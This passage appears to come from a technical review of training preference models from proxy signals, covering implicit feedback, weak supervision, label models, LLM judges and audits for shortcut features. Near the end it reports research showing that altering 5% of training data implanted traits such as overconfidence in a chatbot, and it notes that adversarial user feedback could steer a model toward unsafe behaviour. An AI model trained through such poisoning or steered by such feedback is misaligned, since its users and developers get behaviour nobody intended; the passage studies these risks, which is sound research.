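where each term is 0 or 1. This is the examination model again, with the inclination to act in place of seeing the result. It sorts answers into four groups, only one of which produces a copy. Suppose the model currently gives an answer a 60% chance of being good and its reader a 25% chance of being inclined to act. If no copy appears, the probabilities of the groups are as follows.

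| Answer | User inclined to act | Copy recorded | Probability if there is no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Good | No | No | 0.53 |
| Bad | Yes | No | 0.12 |
| Bad | No | No | 0.35 |

ImplicitRM uses two small networks on top of a language model, one to predict whether the answer is good and the other to predict whether the user will act. The label t for the first network is the total probability of the two "good" groups, which is 1 for a copied answer and 0.53 for this uncopied one. Its loss is

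loss = −t log ŷ − (1 − t) log(1 − ŷ),

where ŷ is the predicted chance that the answer is good. The second network trains in the same way on the total for the two "inclined" groups, which is 0.12 here. The new predictions change the group probabilities, and the process repeats. The arithmetic is the same as in RegressionEM, except that the propensity depends on the conversation instead of a position on a page.

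Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the loss one would get from knowing every user's true preference. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, and nothing in the method guarantees that. Both networks take the same prompt and answer as input, and the copying data determine only the product of their two predictions. If users copy a certain kind of answer 15% of the time, the data fit a 0.60 chance that the answer is good and a 0.25 chance that a user copies a good answer, but they fit 0.30 and 0.50 equally well. With the second pair, an uncopied answer has a 0.18 chance of being good, so the average label is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.30, which the network already predicts. Training therefore won't move the networks away from either solution unless their design happens to favour one. Search engines can separate the two quantities by moving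 a result up or down the page, but ImplicitRM has no equivalent.

The method also assumes that users copy an answer only when they approve of it, never by accident or to complain about it. It further assumes that, given the text of the conversation, a user's inclination to act does not depend on whether they like the answer. This second assumption fails if delighted users copy more readily than satisfied ones.

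Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on three datasets with explicit ratings, not on real copies. They split the answers into good and bad at the median and hid some of the good labels at random. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Missing copy treated as rejection | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
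| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating missing copies as rejections. Several older methods also avoid this, and ImplicitRM's lead over them is small. On two of the datasets, another method had a lower average error. The benefit also depends on how many good answers draw a response. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive approach was about 0.65 when a tenth of good answers drew one and 0.10 when nine-tenths did.

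Wang and colleagues also used the preference models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. An AI judge gave a 7-billion-parameter chatbot 0.84 on the safety test HarmBench when it was trained with the naive preference model, 0.91 with the best alternative and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

These results give little evidence of how well the method handles the problem that motivated it, because the simulation makes the chance of a response depend only on whether the answer is good. A good factual answer and a good casual reply are therefore equally likely to get a response. Real users respond to the two at different rates, so the method could label a good answer as bad because users rarely respond to that kind of answer. A developer could check for this by asking a random sample of users who copied nothing whether the answer had helped.

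### Mouse movements and gaze

Another option is to record more of what users do while they read. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built IFLLM, a dataset of 1,336 questions from 59 paid workers. Each worker chose topics from Wikipedia and asked a chatbot at least three questions about each topic. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two different language models side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and, at the same rate, used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

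The researchers summarised these recordings as features, such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far they read. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, then predicted which answer the worker had preferred. Preference models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With the recordings, accuracy rose to 64%.

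The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, as accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and 63% without the gaze data. Part of the reason is that long answers don't fit in their boxes, so workers have to move the mouse there to scroll. For short answers, the mouse position often had little to do with where the worker was looking, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels influenced the choice. A random forest that used every feature avoided this problem and reached 61%. Some features also cover the time when workers were recording their preferences, which ordinary users don't do.

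The next experiment used the predictions as labels to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. An AI judge then scored each model's answers out of ten. The table shows the average gain over the same models before this training.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
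| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The mouse labels gave nearly three times the gain of the text-only labels. But the most accurate predictions did not produce the best models, and the workers' real choices did no better than guesses from the text. Chang and colleagues attribute the last result to confidence: their training method gives more weight to predictions to which the random forest assigns high confidence, while the workers' choices had no confidence scores. They also suspect that the version with gaze overfitted to noise. Both explanations are plausible, but with so few comparisons, the large gain from the mouse data needs to be replicated. In a small check with 30 prompts and one of the eight models, human judges preferred the answers after training on mouse and gaze labels, but saw no improvement from the text-only labels.

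More fundamentally, this preference model can't score an answer until someone has read it. It can label pairs that users have already seen, but it can't choose the best of 256 new answers or supply rewards for thousands of unread ones. Each new round of training would require recording users again as they read more answers. The workers had also agreed to the recording and knew they would have to choose between the answers, so they may have read more carefully than most people do.

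### Learning from the next message

Users also respond to an answer with another message, which may correct a mistake, repeat an instruction, ask for a different tone or change the subject. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these messages to train a language model, without training a preference model or asking anyone to label the messages.

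One of their examples begins with a user who asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?" The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the same model the original question together with the complaint, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. The advantage of each word (strictly, each token) is

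advantage = log [ P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ].

If the probability of "water" drops from 0.5 to 0.05, its advantage is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that context. Words that become more probable in hindsight get a positive advantage. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, the advantages summed over a whole answer equal the user's reward for it minus a normalising term, which makes the sum comparable to a preference model's score.

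Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback as training data. WildFeedback keeps only chats with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. As a check, they repeated the experiment with 14,000 random conversations from WildChat, the larger collection that WildFeedback came from. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

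| Test | Before | Chats with feedback | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, on following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, on knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and about half or more of each disappears when random chats are used. Results also varied between models. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult Arena Hard prompts. The useful information was in users' replies to the answers in the training data, not in the answers themselves. Older models had written those answers, and training the smaller model only to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

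If the next message is unrelated, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email, it barely changes the probabilities and the model learns almost nothing. This makes the method fairly safe to use on messy data, but it can't learn from users who leave without sending a second message. The researchers had to drop about 6,000 of roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations for this reason. Some of those users had presumably got what they wanted and others had given up.

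The method also depends on how the model interprets the complaint. If a user insists on something false and the model tends to give in, the hindsight version will favour the false answer, and training will reinforce it. In experiments with simulated users who had fixed tastes, 50 interactions were enough for a model to beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, so a user might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour just as quickly.

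## Labels from written rules, and how to combine weak sources

A written rule needs only the text, so it can label text that no one has linked to, voted on or clicked. The developer picks a feature that tends to go with quality, writes a program that checks for it, and runs the program on as many pairs of texts as they like. A model trained on these labels can sometimes do better than the rule itself.

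### BM25 as the only labeller

In *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision* (2017), Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues used the word-matching formula BM25 as their only source of training labels. They searched a document collection with more than six million queries that people typed into AOL's search engine in spring 2006, and kept BM25's top 1,000 results for each. Any two results for the same query could form a training pair, which made about 60 trillion possible pairs.

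In the most successful version, the label for a pair was the first document's share of the two BM25 scores:

P(d₁ above d₂) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

For example, scores of 12 and 8 give 0.6. The researchers also tried training a network to reproduce the BM25 scores themselves, and varied the network's input. One version received only the word counts and document lengths that go into BM25. Another learned an embedding and a weight for every word, and represented each text by the weighted average of its word embeddings.

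The table shows mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. The score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the ranking. People judged the relevance of documents for the test queries, 250 for news and 200 for web pages.

| Ranking method | News articles | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 itself | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| Trained on BM25 pairs, with BM25's own inputs | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Trained to copy BM25 scores, with word embeddings | 24.2 | 10.0 |
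| Trained on BM25 pairs, with word embeddings | 28.4 | 13.9 |
| Trained only on human judgments, with word embeddings | 17.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained on BM25 pairs, then human judgments | 29.1 | 15.2 |

The best network trained only on BM25's labels beat BM25 by 13% on news and 35% on web pages. A network can improve on BM25 by learning which words are related. BM25 doesn't count "car" as a match for "automobile" in a query. But many pages that it ranks highly for "automobile" also contain "car", so over millions of queries a network can learn to represent the two words similarly and rank pages that use only "car" higher. A network that receives only counts can't learn this because its input doesn't include the words. At best it could have matched BM25, and in practice it overfitted and did worse.

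BM25 makes systematic mistakes because it matches exact words. But a network that averages word embeddings can't easily reproduce exact matching, so for that network many of the mistakes probably behave like noise. Training on comparisons between pairs of documents also helped. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a network trained to copy exact scores has to copy their imperfections as well.

The comparison slightly favors the network. BM25 ran with its default settings, and the network only reordered BM25's top 2,000 results, after BM25 had already removed most of the irrelevant documents.

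### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a harder test at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the larger one had recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

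where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 62%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's preference models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

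Part of the trouble was that the students learned the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. More weak labels wouldn't solve the problem either. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student with unlimited data should copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

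Adding a stage in which the large model first learned to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without seeing which answers people preferred, worked better. This recovered another 10–20 points of the gap. In early experiments on other tasks, students also did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, which fits the BM25 result.

Two later papers help explain why a student can beat its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly abrupt change between the two. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. In *The Mechanism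 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for small two-layer preference models that weak labels can draw out knowledge the student already has. Pre-training isn't always necessary, since the BM25 networks beat their supervisor without it, but they had an enormous number of training pairs.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the preference experiment with newer models, using supervisors of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained on six preference datasets and tested each student on its own dataset and on others. They mainly conclude that success on the training dataset can hide failure elsewhere, but their results are better for weak labels than that suggests. With ordinary training, the student beat its supervisor in 9 of 12 cases on its own dataset and in 22 of 24 on other datasets.

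The larger loss came from changing datasets. On unfamiliar data, students averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the remaining loss also appeared in models trained on the original labels. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to their pre-trained state reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points. Unlike a rule about length, however, these supervisors had learned from correct labels for the same kind of data.

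### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A developer with several weak rules can write each one as a labelling function, a small program that takes a preference pair and returns +1 for answer A, −1 for answer B, or 0 to abstain. For example, a function that votes for the answer with fewer insults abstains when neither answer contains any. A function's coverage is the share of pairs on which it votes, and its accuracy is the share of those votes that are right.

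A majority vote counts good and poor rules equally, whereas a label model estimates how accurate each rule is and weights its votes accordingly. Snorkel, a system from 2017, can estimate this accuracy without any correct labels, from how often the rules agree with each other.

Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let vᵢ be the vote of rule i. For simplicity, suppose no rule abstains. Define

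aᵢ = E[vᵢ · y] = 2 × accuracy − 1,

so that a is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose also that the rules make their errors independently, and equally often whichever answer is better. Since y² = 1, the product v₁ · v₂ equals (v₁ · y)(v₂ · y), and therefore

E[v₁ · v₂] = a₁ · a₂.

The left-hand side is the share of pairs on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree, so anyone can calculate it from the votes. Suppose it is 0.30 for rules 1 and 2, 0.24 for rules 1 and 3, and 0.20 for rules 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves a₁², which gives

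a₁ = √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20) = 0.6.

Rule 1 is therefore right 80% of the time, and the same calculation gives 75% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. The square root could also be negative, because rules that were right only 20%, 25% and 30% of the time would agree with one another just as often, so the developer has to assume that the rules are better than chance.

To label a pair, the model gives each vote a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85 for the three rules. The weighted votes add up to the log-odds that A is better. If rules 1 and 2 choose A and rule 3 chooses B, the sum is 1.64, or a probability of 84%.

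Now suppose that rules 1 and 2 both respond to length, so they often make the same mistakes. Each is still right as often as before, but they agree more, and the first product rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The formula now gives

a₁ = √(0.50 × 0.24 / 0.20) = 0.77,

an accuracy of 89%, though nothing has improved. The estimate for rule 2 rises from 75% to 82%. The estimate for rule 3, the only rule with independent evidence, falls from 70% to 65%. When rules 1 and 2 outvote rule 3, the label model now puts the probability that A is better at 95%. The true figure is 74%, because the second vote for A adds little to the first. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, since the rules really do agree that often.

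Human labels can correct part of the error. In *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025), a search team fits the weights to a small set of examples that annotators can label in a few hours, then runs the rest of its training data through the resulting model. This would stop the accuracy of rule 1 from drifting up to 89%. But the model still treats the rules as independent, so in the example it would give 84% instead of 74%.

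### Simple rules on preference data

Hauptvogel and colleagues used Snorkel to extend preference datasets. In each dataset they kept a small set of labelled pairs and looked for features that correlated with the preferred answers. The resulting rules favoured answers that were longer, harder to read, less varied in vocabulary or more positive in tone, or that contained more numbers. GPT-4 also suggested phrases that might be typical of good or bad answers. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, three more rules counted offensive or harmful words.

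The researchers didn't turn every pattern into a rule. In UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, the preferred answers contained more harmful words than the rejected ones. The researchers left this pattern out because they didn't expect it to hold for new data.

The table compares the length rule with the label model that combined all the rules. It shows accuracy on the seed pairs.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Length alone | Label model |
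|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's overall scores | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | Average of GPT-4's scores on separate criteria | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 70.0% | 67.8% |

The other rules added almost nothing to the length rule, though the comparison isn't exact because the length rule abstained on 5–11% of pairs. The most likely reason is that several of the other rules also measure length. A long answer repeats more of its words, which lowers its score for variety, and it has room for more numbers.

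The label model's confidence also seems too high, as expected if it counted the same evidence several times. With a seed of 7,236 pairs from HH-RLHF, it was at least 90% confident about nearly half of the remaining pairs. If its probabilities had been right, about 70% or more of all its labels would have been correct. Measured accuracy was 53%, with a seed twice that size.

Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained preference models on the seed alone and on the seed plus rule-based labels, trying several cut-offs for the label model's confidence. The scores are F1, a measure similar to accuracy, from 0 to 100.

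| Dataset | Seed pairs | Seed only | With the best cut-off | With all rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 58.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
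| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 76.0 |

The rules helped a little when the seed was small. With larger seeds the gain shrank, and on HH-RLHF it became a loss. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because they use the cut-off that did best on the test pairs.

Adding every rule-based label to the larger seeds substantially lowered the preference models' scores, to 52.1, 58.3 and 65.6. These are close to the label model's own accuracy on the same data (53.0%, 56.6% and 64.5%), so the preference models had apparently learned to copy the rules. Burns and colleagues describe this kind of imitation, and few features are easier to imitate than length.

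The researchers had no spare pairs for MT-Bench, so they had two 7-billion-parameter chatbots answer about 24,200 new prompts and applied the rules to those answers. All 13 cut-offs beat the seed alone, but the test had only 386 pairs, and the scores varied between 72 and 78 with no clear pattern.

An example from HH-RLHF shows a limit of such rules. A user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, and the label model ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

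### Language models as labelling functions

Language models can write better rules than these. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs from ten rubrics to use as rules. A program for coherence might measure how far the vocabulary drifts from one part of an answer to the next. Each program scores both answers and abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs from each dataset to set the thresholds and choose the most accurate programs, always fewer than 20. A label model like Snorkel's then combined the chosen programs' votes.

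Across five datasets, the programs matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They were about as accurate as a language model with 13 billion parameters and 47 times as fast. When Huang and colleagues sent the pairs on which the programs had low confidence to a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination was five points more accurate than that model alone and nearly three times as fast. On RewardBench, a preference model trained on the programs' labels scored higher than one trained on labels from a commercial language model, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The programs can still favor responses for their length or formatting, but a developer can read the code and delete the line responsible.

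The more common approach is to have several language models judge each pair directly and take a majority vote. For this to work well, the judges must make different mistakes. They may not, because the models have overlapping training data and similar architectures, and developers reuse the same prompts (*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, 2026). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight language models matched human choices less often than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

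Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to account for the shared mistakes. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

sⱼ = aⱼQ + bⱼC + noise,

where Q is the answer's quality and C is something else that influences the judges, such as length. If Q and C are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between the first two judges' scores is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. In the earlier example, quality would account for 0.30 of the 0.50 and length for the other 0.20. With enough judges, some of whom share only quality, the pattern of covariances can separate the two parts. Across 12 benchmarks, the method cut errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

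The calculation doesn't show which factor is quality, though. By default, *CARE* assumes that quality is the factor with the strongest influence across all the judges. If length influences every judge's scores more than quality does, the method will label length as quality and correct for the wrong factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

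Other developers use human labels to guide the language models from the start. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave each model written guidelines and up to eight comparisons from a human-checked set before having it judge a new pair. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small set of labelled pairs to train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations. The classifier then labels the other pairs. In a small test on HH-RLHF, people preferred a chatbot trained on these labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76% of comparisons. That result used IPO, a relative of DPO. The original labels worked better with DPO itself, which is more sensitive to wrong labels.

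### Preference pairs from user-written text

A language model can also judge answers against something a person wrote. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, call their version of this PUGC. It turns an ordinary text, such as a blog post or a review, into a preference pair:

1. A language model writes a question that the text might answer.
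2. The same model checks that the text contains enough information to answer it, and drops the question if not.
3. The chatbot in training writes several answers.
4. An AI judge scores them, with the original text as a reference.
5. The best and worst answers become the pair.

The researchers made pairs from 60,000 texts and used them to train a version of Mistral 7B, an open chatbot, with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length.

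| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| Questions from a standard collection, no reference | 26.6% |
| Questions from user texts, no reference | 31.1% |
| Questions from user texts, original text as reference | 35.9% |
| Questions from user texts, random text as reference | 16.7% |

PUGC beat the standard collection by 9.4 points. About half of that gain came from the questions alone, and the rest came from the reference texts. The reference texts also made the AI judge more reliable, raising its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo from 55% to 66% on 202 pairs. Using a random text as the reference removed all the benefit of training, presumably because the judge was rewarding answers for resembling something irrelevant.

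The choice of judge matters as much as the text. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge with a preference model that had scored very well on RewardBench, the win rate fell to 16.1%, even with the right references. They suspect this happened because the replacement, unlike the original judge, had never learned to use a reference answer. PUGC also made the chatbot worse at school mathematics and coding, where good user texts are scarcer and the judge is weaker.

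The reference text records one person's opinion, which others may not share. In the paper's example, a user writes that a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak. PUGC then labels an answer that recommends the pan as preferred and one that recommends the grill as rejected. Many of the texts come from sites where readers could vote on them, but PUGC doesn't use the votes, so a post that most readers disliked can serve as the reference.

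## Auditing labels for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the proxy label without reflecting what the label is meant to measure, such as when an answer was posted on a forum. Testing on held-out labels won't expose shortcuts, because those labels contain the same ones as the training labels. Labeling rules may also agree only because they share a shortcut. Developers therefore have to test for shortcuts specifically, and it makes sense to start with the easiest tests.

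### Checking a sample by hand

People judge a few hundred pairs carefully, without seeing the proxy labels, and the developer measures how often the two agree. If they agree on a share a of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

At 75% agreement on 400 pairs, the margin of error is ±4 points, which is small enough to compare two sources of labels that differ by ten points. But the overall agreement rate doesn't reveal a shortcut, because it doesn't separate systematic errors from random ones. To find a shortcut, the developer has to compare agreement between slices of the data. If only 50 of the 400 pairs come from a slice, the margin for that slice is ±12 points, and reducing it to ±4 would take about 450 pairs from the slice.

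Choosing the slices first and sampling each one separately is therefore better. Suppose a developer suspects a length bias and draws 200 pairs in which the proxy prefers the longer answer and 200 in which it prefers the shorter. If people agree with 65% of the first group and 85% of the second, the gap is 20 points with a margin of error of about 8, so the proxy's labels are less trustworthy when they favor the longer answer. To estimate overall agreement, the developer weights each slice by its share of the full dataset. If longer answers win 70% of all pairs, overall agreement is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 85% = 71%.

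The gold set contains mistakes too. A perfect proxy would agree only 90% of the time with a gold set that is 10% wrong. Having a second group judge some of the same pairs helps to roughly estimate the highest agreement to expect from a proxy, which was about 77% for the AI safety proposals described earlier.

### Comparing preferred and rejected items

The next test needs no new judgments. The developer takes the pairs in which only one item has some feature and counts how often that item won. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open preference models. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in the pair to use a list or similar structure, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one to use technical jargon.

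A feature that rarely differs between the two answers can't have much effect on the labels as a whole. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, account for this by multiplying two numbers:

strength = κ × relevance.

A feature's strength is its relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa (κ). Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the feature more than the other. Among those pairs, κ here equals twice the rate at which the answer with more of the feature wins, minus one. If a feature differs in 60% of pairs and the answer with more of it wins 64% of those, κ is 0.28 and the strength is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.17. Findeis and colleagues found a strength of 0.17 for structured formatting in votes from Chatbot Arena. Verbosity came next at 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. An AI model judged which answer showed each feature more, so its errors affect these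 figures.

When different groups labelled the same data, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets from non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The differences are small, but they suggest that careful judges rely less on length.

Testing many features produces false alarms. Among 40 features with no real connection to the labels, about two will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Findeis and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of features tested.

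An imbalance doesn't show whether people want the feature. To find out, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add a feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions had passed through the same rewriter, so they differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each of five features. The researchers then compared the majority choice with the scores of four preference models trained on the Skywork data.

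The models disagreed with people on about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. With 100 pairs per feature, the margins of error are around ten points, much smaller than this difference. The large imbalance in favour of structure therefore reflected something people like, while the imbalance in favour of jargon, which looked harmless, accompanied a serious error. A developer who removed only the feature with the largest imbalance would have removed structure and left the jargon error in place.

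### Training on inputs that should carry no signal

A model that can predict the labels from inputs with no information about quality must be using a shortcut. The usual measure of success is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive item has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

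In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used tests like this on CreativePreferences, which they believe is the largest and broadest dataset of preferences across creative fields. It contains 2.8 million texts and draws its labels from 317 million judgments that people made for their own reasons. Its 42 tasks cover mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The labels come from gatekeepers, such as reviewers who accept or reject conference papers; curators, such as editors who choose stories for a homepage; and crowds who vote, cite or follow.

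For Stack Exchange's mathematics board, the researchers labelled an answer good if the asker had accepted it and it had at least three net votes, and bad if its score was zero or lower. They matched the two groups for length and position in the thread. A simple model given only the question still predicted whether the answer was good with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the same kind of model given only the answer. The answer-only model could therefore have got almost all of its predictive power from what the questions were about.

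Sorting the questions into 100 topics and balancing each one barely helped, because phrasing as well as topic predicted the label. It worked better to estimate from each question's text how likely its answer was to be labelled good, then draw equal numbers of good and bad answers at each level of that estimate and from each three-year period. The AUC fell to 0.47 from the question alone, but only to 0.62 from the answer. The answer's lead over the question grew from 0.01 to 0.15, and only that lead is evidence about the quality of answers. A stronger model might still find signal in the questions.

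Comparing two answers to the same question removes this shortcut but leaves others. In 411,604 such pairs, always picking the earlier answer would find the higher-scored one 67.3% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would do so only 52.9% of the time. The text can also contain information from after the answer was posted. Words such as "edit" and "added" predicted good answers even in the balanced data, and people often add them after the votes have come in.

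The identity of the judge can also be a shortcut. For US patent applications, Spangher and colleagues calculated how often each examiner had granted other applications. That rate alone predicted whether an application was granted with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.65–0.66 for simple models given the application itself. A model trained on such labels partly learns which kinds of application go to lenient examiners.

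Other versions of the test damage or restrict the text. Shuffling the words destroys arguments, plots and punchlines but preserves length, vocabulary and punctuation, so a model that still predicts the labels is probably relying on those features. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains classifiers on style alone to check whether they can separate its preferred and rejected answers. It then has a language model paraphrase every answer and checks whether preference models still choose the same answers. It concludes that superficial style doesn't explain their choices.

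### Planting an artefact

An audit may find nothing because the labels are clean or because the audit is weak. To tell which, a developer can add a known shortcut to a copy of the data and see whether the audit finds it.

Spangher and colleagues planted a footnote mark at the end of 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. If one joke is drawn at random from each group, the probability that only the popular one has the mark is 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47, and the probability that only the unpopular one has it is 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.07. The remaining 0.46 are ties. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.70 from the mark alone, nearly as high as the 0.75 of their best model on the unaltered jokes.

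They then wrote two scoring criteria that depended on the mark. One named it openly, and the other disguised it as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". Both failed the audit, with the AUC of each dropping from about 0.70 to 0.50 among jokes that all had the mark or all lacked it. Two genuine criteria, including one for whether a joke's reveal is easy to locate, kept their predictive power in the same comparison.

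The shuffling test, however, did not detect the deliberately planted shortcut. Both criteria checked for the shortcut at the end of the joke, and shuffling moved it elsewhere. Scores on shuffled jokes therefore no longer predicted popularity, which made both criteria appear to measure something meaningful. A developer who had used only that test would have accepted criteria that relied on the shortcut.

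Real leaks can be much rarer than the planted mark. Of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, 85 contained a notice that a bot had merged the change. The website often recorded these merges as rejections. A classifier trained on short strings of characters detected "[WIP]", a common label for unfinished work, but not the bot notice. Directly comparing recorded acceptance rates did reveal the notice, since the rate was 19% for titles with it and 86% for the others.

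A planted shortcut should therefore be about as rare and subtle as the ones the developer is worried about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered a chatbot's training data for only 5% of prompts, both in the examples it first learned to imitate and in the preference pairs that followed. This was enough to teach it overconfidence, cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared in half of its answers to one set of test prompts.

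### Finding features nobody thought of

Auditors can count only the features they have thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a list of features without being told what they are, and describes each input using only a few of them.

Their method has four steps:

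1. Turn each answer into an embedding, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four per pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference in words. A second model checks the description on up to 300 other pairs.
4. Test whether each feature predicts the label.

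The last step uses logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature in the difference between the answers, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ prevents features that merely accompany long answers from getting credit for length.

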